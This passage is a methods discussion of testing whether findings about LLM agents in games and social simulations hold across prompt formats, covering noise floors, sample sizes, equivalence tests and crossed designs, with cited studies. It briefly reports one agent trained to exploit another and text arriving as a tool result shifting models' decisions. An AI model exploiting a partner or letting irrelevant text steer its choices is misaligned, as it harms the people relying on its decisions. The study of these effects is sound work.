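They scored the business and friendship stories without running any models, using rates they had read off Lorè and Heydari's charts. To be cautious, they also reduced every effect by 30%, which they don't present as an estimate of the reading error. With this reduction, GPT-3.5 scored 0.967, LLaMa-2 0.731 and GPT-4 0.651. Without it, the scores would be about 0.95, 0.62 and 0.50.

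GPT-3.5 had the highest score mainly because it seldom cooperated in either story. But it played the easiest game, Prisoner's Delight, worse than any other model. Cooperating in that game pays more whatever the other player does, yet GPT-3.5 cooperated only 19% of the time as an executive and 43% as a friend, while GPT-4 always cooperated.

A tester can guard against this by including a change that ought to affect behaviour, such as swapping the payoffs of the two actions. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also suggest, but do not report, a fitted measure of how strongly an agent responds to payoffs:

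P(C) = exp(λΔu) / (1 + exp(λΔu))

Here P(C) is the probability of cooperating, and Δu is the expected gain from cooperating instead of defecting. If λ is 0, the payoffs have no influence and the agent cooperates half the time. The larger λ is, the more reliably the agent picks the action with the higher expected payoff. Fitting λ requires assuming what the agent expects the other player to do, so the payoff swap is probably the safer check.

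### The noise floor and the number of calls

Two batches of calls with the same prompt will also differ. If the true rate of A is 50%, two batches of 100 calls differ by 5.6 percentage points on average, and by more than about 14 points one time in twenty. These are the expected values of each measure in that case, next to the worked example:

| Measure | Table and prose | Two batches from one 50/50 prompt |
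|---|---|---|
| Size of the shift | 21 points | 5.6 points |
| Total variation distance | 0.21 | 0.056 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.032 bits | 0.0036 bits |
| Robustness score | 0.968 | 0.996 |
| Paired agreement | 48% | 50% |

The observed shift is well above the noise floor. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 35 points, so the example is good evidence of an effect but only a rough estimate of its size.

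Distances can't be negative, so chance always pushes their average above zero. For k actions and n calls per rendering, the divergence between two batches from the same prompt averages roughly

(k − 1) / (4n ln 2) bits

With ten actions in regular use and 24 calls per rendering, the floor, which is the distance expected even when the rendering has no effect, is about 0.135 bits. A model unaffected by the rendering would therefore score about 0.86 for robustness. The formula for the floor is only approximate when some actions are rare. It is safer to measure the floor by running one rendering twice, with the same number of calls as in the real comparison, and calculating the distance between the two runs.

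The number of calls needed depends on the smallest shift a tester wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, each rendering needs about

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

When the rate is near 50%, detecting a 20-point shift takes about 100 calls per rendering, a 10-point shift about 390, and a 5-point shift about 1,570. Halving the shift quadruples the number of calls needed. With 100 calls per rendering, a tester would detect a real 5-point shift only about 11% of the time.

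### Ten rounds are not ten independent decisions

These formulas assume that every decision is independent, which moves in the same game are not.

The *effective sample size* corrects for this. With N decisions in total, m decisions per run and an average correlation ρ between decisions in the same run, it is

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Thirty runs of ten rounds contain 300 decisions. If the correlation between decisions in the same run is 0.5, they give as much information as 300/5.5, or about 55, independent decisions. The standard error for a rate of 50% is then 6.8 percentage points, compared with 2.9 if all 300 decisions were independent.

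Playing longer games hardly increases the effective sample. Doubling the length to 20 rounds raises it from 55 to 57, and no length would raise it above 60. Adding runs helps more, but detecting a 5-point shift at this correlation would take about 860 ten-round runs per rendering. This is another reason to begin with fixed histories, because a tester can avoid most of the dependence by taking one decision from each of many recorded games.

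The correlation can also be negative. An agent that always alternates chooses A five times in every ten-round game, so its count of A varies less between games than it would if its choices were independent.

A *bootstrap* handles both cases without a formula. For each condition, Lorè and colleagues drew 100 whole games at random, allowing repeats, from the 100 they had run, then recalculated the effect. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Because each game stays intact, the interval reflects any dependence among its rounds and between its two players.

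### Shuffling, pairing and testing several differences

A *permutation test* estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. In the worked example, a program pools all 200 replies, randomly labels 100 of them "table" and the other 100 "prose", and recalculates the shift. After thousands of shuffles, about 0.5% of the random shifts are 21 points or larger in either direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The test works with any of the distances above. For repeated games, the program has to shuffle whole games rather than individual moves.

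If both renderings use the same histories, the program should swap the labels only within each history. Some histories lead to far more cooperation than others, and comparing the renderings within each one removes that variation.

Sharing a random seed can make the comparison even more precise. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and chooses A if the number is below the model's probability of A. If that probability is 0.41 under one rendering and 0.62 under the other, and both use the same draw, they disagree only when the draw falls between those values, which happens 21% of the time. The paired difference then has about a third of the variance it would have with independent draws, so the test needs about a third as many calls. Most of this advantage disappears when the model reasons before choosing, because one different word early on can change the rest of the text.

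The two prompts in a pair should be run in separate contexts. In *Simulating Lay Health-Seeking Behavior with LLM Personas and Illness Vignettes*, Harada (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a fictional person with some symptoms and asked what the person would do next, from resting at home to calling an ambulance. One prompt described the person in a short narrative and the other in a list of attributes such as "budget=tight". When the model answered both prompts in one batch, it chose the same action for both in all 40 cases. Harada's explanation is that the model could copy its earlier answers when giving the later ones.

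When Harada ran the prompts separately on 24 other cases, the actions differed in none in the first run, two in the second and eleven in the third. The settings of these early runs were not recorded, so something other than the prompt may have changed between them. Sending the calls for both prompts in random order would have spread any such change evenly across the two.

Comparing three runs with each other takes three tests, and every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. *Holm correction* limits the risk of even one false alarm across the whole set. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, and no corrected value may be lower than the one before it. Harada's corrected values imply these uncorrected ones:

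| Runs compared | Uncorrected p-value | Multiplied by | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and third | 0.00098 | 3 | 0.0029 |
| Second and third | 0.0117 | 2 | 0.023 |
| First and second | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

The third run still differs significantly from the other two after the correction. A researcher who stopped after the first run would have reported that the prompt made no difference.

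### When the difference is not significant

A non-significant result may mean that the renderings have the same effect or that the test was too small to detect a difference. Suppose the agent chooses A 52 times out of 100 with the table and 49 times out of 100 with the prose. The 3-point difference is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to +17 points, so the data are also compatible with a substantial effect.

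An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter, such as 10 points either way. The test shows equivalence at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end of the margin.)

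With 100 calls per rendering, the 90% interval in this example runs from about −9 to +15 points, so the equivalence test fails. With 1,000 calls per rendering and the same rates, it runs from −1 to +7 points, and the renderings count as equivalent. With 5,000 calls, the difference would be statistically significant but still well inside the margin.

The margin should depend on the finding the researcher wants to protect. If a treatment raises cooperation by 8 points, showing that two renderings differ by less than 10 points is not enough, because an 8-point difference between renderings could still account for the whole finding. With a margin of 5 points, the test needs about 1,710 calls per rendering to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence, even when the true difference is zero.

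### Stable answers to each prompt

Repeating a prompt measures variation only under that prompt, so identical answers don't show that a result is robust, although researchers sometimes conclude that they do. At temperature zero, an agent could always cooperate when the prompt uses a table and always defect when it uses prose, and repeating either prompt alone would not reveal the difference.

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, found an extreme case of this in a scientific task. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 received a table of statistical results and had to select the 20 most promising of 127 genes. At temperature zero, ten runs of the same prompt gave nearly identical lists. Riasat then compared the lists from two versions of the prompt using the *Jaccard index*, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either:

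| Model | Jaccard index between the two prompts | Genes in common, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.08 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 20 |

The second prompt changed the task, although Riasat calls the difference a minor wording change. The first instruction was to rank by both effect size and statistical evidence, and the second was to rank mainly by effect size. Gemini's new list may therefore have been the right response to the new instruction. The result is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording, but it shows that near-perfect repeatability on one prompt can't predict how a model will answer a different one.

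Claude's perfect agreement is not reassuring either. When another prompt asked for a ranked list, none of the 20 gene names Claude returned in each run were in the table. If Claude was also ignoring the table here, its list would have stayed the same under any ranking rule, much as an agent that ignores the game gets a perfect robustness score.

In later runs, Harada tried to separate the effect of the prompt from that of temperature. Harada used 24 cases with warning signs of an emergency and 24 without, and repeated each prompt eight to ten times at temperature 0 and at temperature 1. In the cases without warning signs, the two prompts led to different actions 82.1% of the time at temperature 0 and 81.9% at temperature 1. Harada concludes that random sampling alone does not explain the prompt effect.

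The study doesn't report how often two runs of the same prompt disagreed, which is the noise floor for this comparison, but its repeatability figures allow a rough estimate. At temperature 0, the most common action in each case made up an average of 56% of the replies to the narrative prompt, so two runs of that prompt must have disagreed in 49% to 71% of cases. The observed 82.1% is above that range, so the prompts did make a difference.

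At temperature 1, the most common action made up only 39% of the replies. Random variation alone would produce a figure somewhere between 68% and 87%, so it could account for the whole 81.9%. Harada's conclusion therefore holds at temperature 0, but the similar figure at temperature 1 adds almost no support.

Differences in content may explain part of the effect. In the published excerpts, the narrative includes the person's tendency to hesitate unless the situation feels serious. The list leaves this out and describes the person's anxiety and trust in healthcare as medium.

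Harada also finds that the prompt changed the overall distribution of actions more than temperature did, with divergences of 0.15 to 0.20 bits for the prompt and 0.02 to 0.07 for temperature. But each prompt comparison used 24 replies per side, while the temperature comparisons pooled about 200 or more. With ten actions, chance alone could produce divergences of up to about 0.135 bits in the prompt comparisons and about 0.015 in the temperature comparisons. The actual chance levels are probably somewhat lower, because both sides covered the same cases and the model may have used some actions rarely. Much of the gap between the prompt and temperature results may still come from the difference in sample size, and pooling the prompt comparisons in the same way would show how much.

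## Repeating an experiment under several renderings

Suppose a researcher tells some agents that the other player is a copy of them, tells a control group nothing about the other player, and finds that the first group cooperates more. Both groups read their prompts in prose. To learn whether the finding depends on the prose format, the researcher has to repeat both the treatment and the control under other renderings.

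Checking only whether the rendering changes the control group's behaviour can mislead in both directions:

| | Control | Treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, prose | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| Example 1, table | 25% | 45% | +20 points |
| Example 2, prose | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| Example 2, table | 50% | 50% | 0 |

In example 1, the table lowers cooperation by 25 points, but the finding about the treatment still holds. In example 2, the finding does not hold across renderings, even though the control groups behave identically. Treatment effects are harder to compare when rates are near 0% or 100%, because if control agents already cooperate 95% of the time under one rendering, no treatment can add 20 points there.

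### Crossing the treatment with the rendering

In a *crossed design*, every rendering appears both with the treatment and without it. Four renderings and two conditions make eight cells, and each rendering gives its own estimate of the treatment effect.

The treatment is text too, so it appears as a sentence in the prose, a row in the table, and a labelled field in the JSON. An agent may attend more to a separate row than to the fourth sentence of a paragraph, and this alone could make the effect larger in the table. Giving the control group a neutral row of the same length at least rules out the presence of an extra row as the cause.

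Researchers should choose the renderings before the first run, and reject any clumsy ones then, for reasons unrelated to the agents' choices. If they wait until they see the effect vanish in two of six renderings, they can always find something clumsy about those two to justify discarding them.

The required reply format and the parser should stay the same in every cell. Recording unreadable replies as defections can distort a treatment effect as well as a single cooperation rate. Suppose the true cooperation rate is 50% in the control condition and 70% in the treatment condition. If 12% of replies are unreadable in both conditions, the measured effect shrinks from 20 points to 17.6. If 12% are unreadable only in the treatment condition, it shrinks to 11.6.

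The researcher also has to state in advance which claim should hold across renderings. It might be that the treatment changes behaviour at all, that it raises cooperation, or that it raises cooperation by 20 points within some tolerance. Claims about size need the most calls to test. Comparing two effects means measuring four rates instead of two, so when rates are near 50%, detecting a 10-point difference between effects takes about 780 calls per cell, twice as many as detecting a 10-point effect.

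### One experiment, two intervals

Imagine a treatment tested under four renderings, with 200 independent calls per cell and rates near 50%. Each effect then has a standard error of 5 points:

| Rendering | Effect on action A | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | +20 points | 10 to 30 |
| Bullets | +18 points | 8 to 28 |
| Table | +3 points | −7 to 13 |
| JSON | −4 points | −14 to 6 |

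If the true effect were the same under all four renderings, chance would produce differences this large only about once in a thousand experiments. The treatment effect therefore depends on the rendering. But the interval for the JSON result reaches +6, so it isn't evidence that the effect reverses.

The average effect is 9 points. How uncertain it is depends on what the researcher wants to claim:

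these four renderings: 9.25 ± 1.96 × 5/√4, or about 4 to 14

renderings of this kind: 9.25 ± 3.18 × 11.6/√4, or about −9 to 28

The first calculation treats the four renderings as a fixed set, so its only uncertainty comes from the randomness of the calls. It supports the claim that the treatment raises A on average across these four renderings. That is useful to a company that runs exactly these four, provided it weights them by use. If 90% of its agents read JSON and 10% read prose, the weighted average effect is about −2 points.

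The second treats the renderings as a sample from the many that someone could have written. The 11.6 is the standard deviation of the four effects, and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.18 because four values give only a rough estimate of how much effects vary. This interval includes zero, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that the treatment raises A whatever the template.

More calls would hardly help with the general claim. The four effects have a variance of about 136, of which sampling error accounts for 25 and real differences between renderings for the other 111. Extra calls can remove only the 25. If the average and the real differences stayed the same, other designs would give these intervals:

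| Design | Total calls | For these renderings | For renderings of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 renderings, 200 calls per cell | 1,600 | 4 to 14 | −9 to 28 |
| 4 renderings, 2,000 calls per cell | 16,000 | 8 to 11 | −8 to 26 |
| 16 renderings, 50 calls per cell | 1,600 | 4 to 14 | 2 to 17 |

Spreading the same 1,600 calls over sixteen renderings tests the general claim far better than making ten times as many calls on four renderings.

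The effect varies so much between renderings that even a precise average wouldn't let another programmer predict it closely for a new template. With these four renderings, the 95% prediction interval for a fifth runs from about −29 to 48 points. With a very large number of renderings, it would still run from about −11 to 30.

The average also doesn't show that the treatment worked in running text and bullets but hardly at all in the two formats that put data into labelled fields. Four results are too few to establish that labelled fields weaken the treatment's effect, but a researcher could test this with new renderings, such as another labelled format.

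### Passive exposure in six formats

Few studies of agents have repeated a whole experiment in this way. *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested whether text that a model reads can change an unrelated decision. In 24 everyday office tasks, the model chose between a more and a less cautious action, such as ordering a second proofread or publishing after one. Some prompts included, before the task, a report of about 300 words on other organizations. It described either failures, such as defects and delays, or work that went well, and contained no facts about the case at hand.

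Averaged over eight models, reports of failures lowered the share of less cautious choices by 24.6 percentage points, and reports of success raised it by 25.3. The researchers crossed this treatment with six prompt formats and both orders of the two options. The formats combined two styles of answer label with three treatments of the instruction to reply with a label only. For the five open-weight models, the average effects in percentage points were:

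| Position of the instruction | Labels | Reports of failures | Reports of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | A/B | −8.5 | +14.8 |
| Absent | (A)/(B) | −10.2 | +21.4 |
| After the question | A/B | −16.0 | +19.5 |
| After the question | (A)/(B) | −24.4 | +25.4 |
| System message | A/B | −10.0 | +20.0 |
| System message | (A)/(B) | −15.4 | +28.1 |

The direction held in all twelve averages, although the interval for the first −8.5 includes zero. It also held in every format for each of the three proprietary models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 4.7. The size varied by format, and the effect of reading about failures was nearly three times as large in one format as in another.

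Reports of failures made Gemma 4 E4B more cautious in some formats and less cautious in others. In a separate test that used only the format with parenthesized labels and the instruction after the question, the reports made Gemma about 18 points more cautious. But their average effect over all six formats was almost exactly zero, so in the other five they must have made it about 4 points less cautious on average. A researcher who had used only the format from the separate test would have reported a clear effect that doesn't hold in general.

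That separate test also varied how the report reached the model. When the same text arrived as a tool result instead of a user's document, the effect kept its direction in four of the five open-weight models. Mistral Small 3.2 went from 24 points more cautious after reports of failures to 14 points less cautious. The text's position and the surrounding messages changed along with its source, so the test can't separate their effects.

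Zheng and colleagues show why the results should include both conditions. They added an instruction to evaluate the material critically, which made models more cautious even without a report of failures. The rate of less cautious choices fell from about 43% to 34% without a report, but only from about 29% to 25% with one. Because the control group moved further than the exposed group, the effect of the reports shrank from −14.1 to −8.9 points. The researchers call this "baseline-induced pseudo-robustness", and without both rates it could be mistaken for greater resistance to irrelevant text.

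The six formats are similar, and none of them turns prose into a table. The result is therefore good evidence that the direction persists under small changes around the question, but it provides little evidence about larger changes of layout.

### Opponent shaping with a payoff table

Replication is harder to set up when the agents learn. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of agents built on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, as the agents played each other. An ordinary learner updated after every 20-round game. The other agent, the *shaper*, updated only after five games, so it could learn how its play changed what its opponent learned.

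In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1.00 point per round each. A shaper trained an ordinary learner to keep cooperating while the shaper defected. The shaper earned 3.96 points per round and the learner earned 0.10.

The researchers then retrained the agents with two other prompts. One gave the payoffs as a table instead of a sentence, in the format the model itself produced when they asked it for a payoff table. The other reversed the order of the two actions. They did this for three games, with five training runs each. The shaper's average points per round were:

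| Game | Original prompt | Payoff table | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3.96 | 3.50 | 3.99 |
| Matching Pennies | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Chicken | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.77 |

In Matching Pennies, the winner takes one point from the loser each round, so the maximum is 1 per round. In Chicken, the highest payoff is 3, for driving straight while the other player swerves. Exploitation therefore persisted in all three games. It was weaker in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoff table, although 3.50 is more than the 3 points each player gets for mutual cooperation. In Chicken with the reversed order, exploitation failed in one of the five runs, where both players swerved.

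However, the training procedure varied between prompts. With the reversed order, untrained agents chose the cooperative action almost every time, and some runs never moved away from it. Garcia Segura and colleagues added a reward for exploration in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, and they also changed other training settings for several prompts. Their results show that shaping can work under each prompt after some tuning, but not that the original procedure would have worked under all of them.

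The replication also lacks controls, since the paper reports no pairs of ordinary learners trained with the new prompts. This matters most for the reversed order, where agents started out cooperating. If two ordinary learners had kept cooperating, they would have earned 3 points each, and the shaper's advantage over the control would have been about 1 point instead of 3.

### A project brief with one more rule

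Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave agents a project with up to 18 steps, such as choosing a supplier and placing an order. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished ones again. The agent had to carry out each step once, when it was due, and repeat a step only if explicitly told to. It failed the whole episode if it made a single mistake.

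The experiment varied how the agent received a record of the project's progress. Some agents had only the conversation. Others also saw an accurate checklist, or received an instruction each turn such as "already done". In the strongest version, a program gave the same instructions and also refused any action that broke the rules. On ten-step projects, Qwen3-235B without reasoning succeeded in 38% of episodes with only the conversation, 55% with the checklist, 84% with the instructions, and 98% when the program also refused actions.

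These figures come from an amended brief, which added that the agent should perform each step only once. When the agents ran without reasoning, the order of the four versions never reversed under either brief. The success rates of the three stronger versions changed by at most 6 points, and most of the change was in the agents that had only the conversation.

Those agents were the control group, so the measured treatment effect was much smaller under the amended brief. With reasoning on, Qwen3-235B working from the conversation alone succeeded in 29% of ten-step projects under the original brief and 80% under the amended one. With the program that refused wrong actions, the success rate was 95% under the amended brief and at least 88% in every setting of this test. The program's advantage therefore fell from at least 59 percentage points to 15. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded in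 all 32 of its conversation-only episodes once the brief stated the rule, so the program could not raise its success rate.

The two briefs differ in content because the amended one contains a rule that the original lacks. Under the original brief, an instruction such as "already done" also gave agents a hint of the missing rule, so part of its advantage came from that information. The comparison under the amended brief is therefore fairer.

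The researchers also changed the schedule of test requests between the two briefs, which can make a direct comparison misleading. From the conversation alone, DeepSeek without reasoning succeeded in 69% of episodes with the original brief and schedule, in 4 of 32 (13%) with the original brief and the new schedule, and in 11 of 32 (34%) with the amended brief and the new schedule. Under the new schedule, stating the rule in the brief almost tripled DeepSeek's success rate. If all three figures come from the same size of project, comparing only the first and last would suggest that stating the rule halved it.

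Another test by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to a change of wording alone. A second model rewrote all the user's requests, and the researchers compared 64 matched episodes:

| What the agent had | Original requests | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 41% | 50% |
| Checklist | 62% | 61% |
| Instruction each turn | 92% | 58% |
| Instruction and refusal of wrong actions | 100% | 78% |

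With the rewritten requests, the 30-point advantage of instructions over a checklist disappeared. The program has to use a model to identify which step the user means before it can issue an instruction. The model was always right with the original requests, but its accuracy fell to about 97.6% with the rewritten ones. Over 44 turns, that is about one mistake per episode, and one mistake is often enough to make the episode fail. Adding a whole rule to the brief had not changed the ranking, so the apparent size of a prompt change is a poor guide to what it will break.

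### The Social Simulation Audit Card

The studies above each decided for themselves what counted as surviving. Ye and colleagues propose a standard form for such decisions, the Social Simulation Audit Card. It accompanies a taxonomy called TRAILS, which lists five kinds of change to how a simulation presents information and eight kinds of change to the simulation itself, such as its network or its rules of interaction. The card has five steps:

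1. State the claim, how far it should generalize, and which property must survive, such as an effect's direction or its size within a tolerance.
2. Classify each planned change with TRAILS, and say whether it corresponds to something meaningful in the situation under study.
3. Register the changes, the models, the number of runs and the criterion for survival before looking at results.
4. Report the size and uncertainty of every shift, and whether the claim met the criterion.
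5. Give a verdict and limit the claim accordingly.

A claim is *robust* if it meets the criterion under every change tested and the tests have enough coverage and precision. It is *scope-limited* if it holds only under some of the meaningful conditions, for example in simulated networks where most neighbours already agree. It is *implementation-sensitive* if a choice that isn't meaningful in this way, such as the format of a persona, substantially changes the conclusion. Otherwise it is *inconclusive*.

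The verdict depends heavily on the claim being tested. The treatment's effects under the four renderings were 20, 18, 3 and −4 points. The claim that the treatment raises A by at least 10 points is implementation-sensitive, because the upper end of the JSON interval is only 6 points. The weaker claim that it raises A under every rendering is inconclusive, because the table and JSON results are compatible with either a small increase or a small decrease.

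Ye and colleagues' two audits show why a claim needs a stated criterion. They classified the claim of "stable cooperation" among GPT-5.2 agents as implementation-sensitive because of the large drop with a bulleted persona. But they could not say whether the claim survived a 6.2-point shift from another format change, because they had not specified a tolerance. Their claim that the social network formed an echo chamber was inconclusive because the measurements changed but there was no criterion for how much clustering makes an echo chamber.

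Both audits also measure levels of behaviour rather than treatment effects. Researchers can also use the card for treatment effects, but only if they run the control under every rendering, which the card's five steps don't explicitly require.

The number of renderings needed depends on how the result will be used. In their May paper, Ye and colleagues ask for modest checks when a simulation is only used to suggest hypotheses, stronger ones when it is meant to explain why something happens, and the strongest when it is meant to guide policy. They don't say how many renderings each use requires. A researcher who wants to call a result robust therefore has an incentive to test few renderings, since each additional one is another chance to fail, and a reviewer has to judge whether the renderings tested were enough.

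The card draws on two methods from psychology. Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed *multiverse analysis* in 2016. Researchers make many defensible choices when they process data, such as which participants to exclude. In a multiverse analysis, they report the result under every reasonable combination of these choices instead of just one. Uri Simonsohn and colleagues published *specification-curve analysis* in 2020. In this method, researchers sort the estimates from all reasonable analyses by size, show which choices led to each, and test whether the whole set could have arisen without any real effect.

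The analogy is limited because a multiverse analysis reuses the same data, while an agent experiment needs new runs for each new rendering. A thousand analyses of the same data take little more work than ten, but their results aren't independent. Results from new runs are easier to combine, but collecting them takes much more compute.

### Many templates on a small budget

Statistical models can reduce that expense. In 2024, Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues introduced PromptEval, a method that estimates a model's accuracy under many templates without running every question under every template. FormatSpread looks for the best and worst formats, whereas PromptEval estimates the whole distribution. In its simplest form, it assumes that the log-odds of a correct answer to question j under template i are

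θ_i − β_j

where θ_i measures how favourable the template is and β_j how hard the question is. Each template runs on a few questions. The method estimates both sets of numbers from those answers and predicts the missing ones. Its inventors reported that it could estimate the distribution of accuracy over 100 templates on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, for about the cost of running two templates in full.

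A researcher could adapt the idea to agents by replacing correct answers with choices of A, and questions with recorded game histories. But the simple model has no term for a treatment. Adding one common term would assume that the treatment shifts the log-odds equally under every template, which is the very thing the experiment is supposed to test. The log-odds of A need a separate adjustment for each template:

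θ_i − β_j + t(δ + γ_i)

Here t is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it, δ is the average effect, and γ_i is how much the effect under template i differs from that average. The spread of the γ values shows how much the finding depends on the template. Estimating these values requires running both conditions under each template, so the reduction in runs will probably be smaller than when estimating accuracy alone.

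### What agreement across renderings leaves open

The interval for "renderings of this kind" assumes that the renderings are independent draws from a larger collection, but usually one person writes them all. That person may open every version with the goal, always describe the opponent in the same phrase, and never think to leave out the round number. Their table and prose versions will then be more alike than two templates from different laboratories, and an interval based on them will be too narrow. A better set would come from several people who work from the same list of facts without seeing each other's prompts, or from templates already used in published studies.

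Researchers also have no agreed collection of renderings to draw from. They could disagree about whether it should include translations, prompts with spelling mistakes or layouts that nobody uses in practice, and the choice affects the average. If the experiment with four renderings had included two more versions of the prose, each with an effect of 20 points, the average would have risen from 9 points to 13 without any change in how the model behaves. Results for each rendering are therefore more useful to readers than the average alone.

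The number of model calls rises quickly in games. Four renderings, two conditions and 200 runs per cell make 1,600 runs. If each run is a ten-round game between two agents, that comes to 32,000 calls, or 128,000 for four models. A laboratory could replay fixed histories first, then run full games only for the renderings in which the effect differed most.

A result can be the same under every rendering and still be wrong about people, so researchers still need to compare it with human data, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. Agreement across renderings also doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in deployment, where an agent may receive its information by another route. Mistral's response to reports of failures reversed when the text came from a tool, and testing layouts only in the user's message would not have revealed this.
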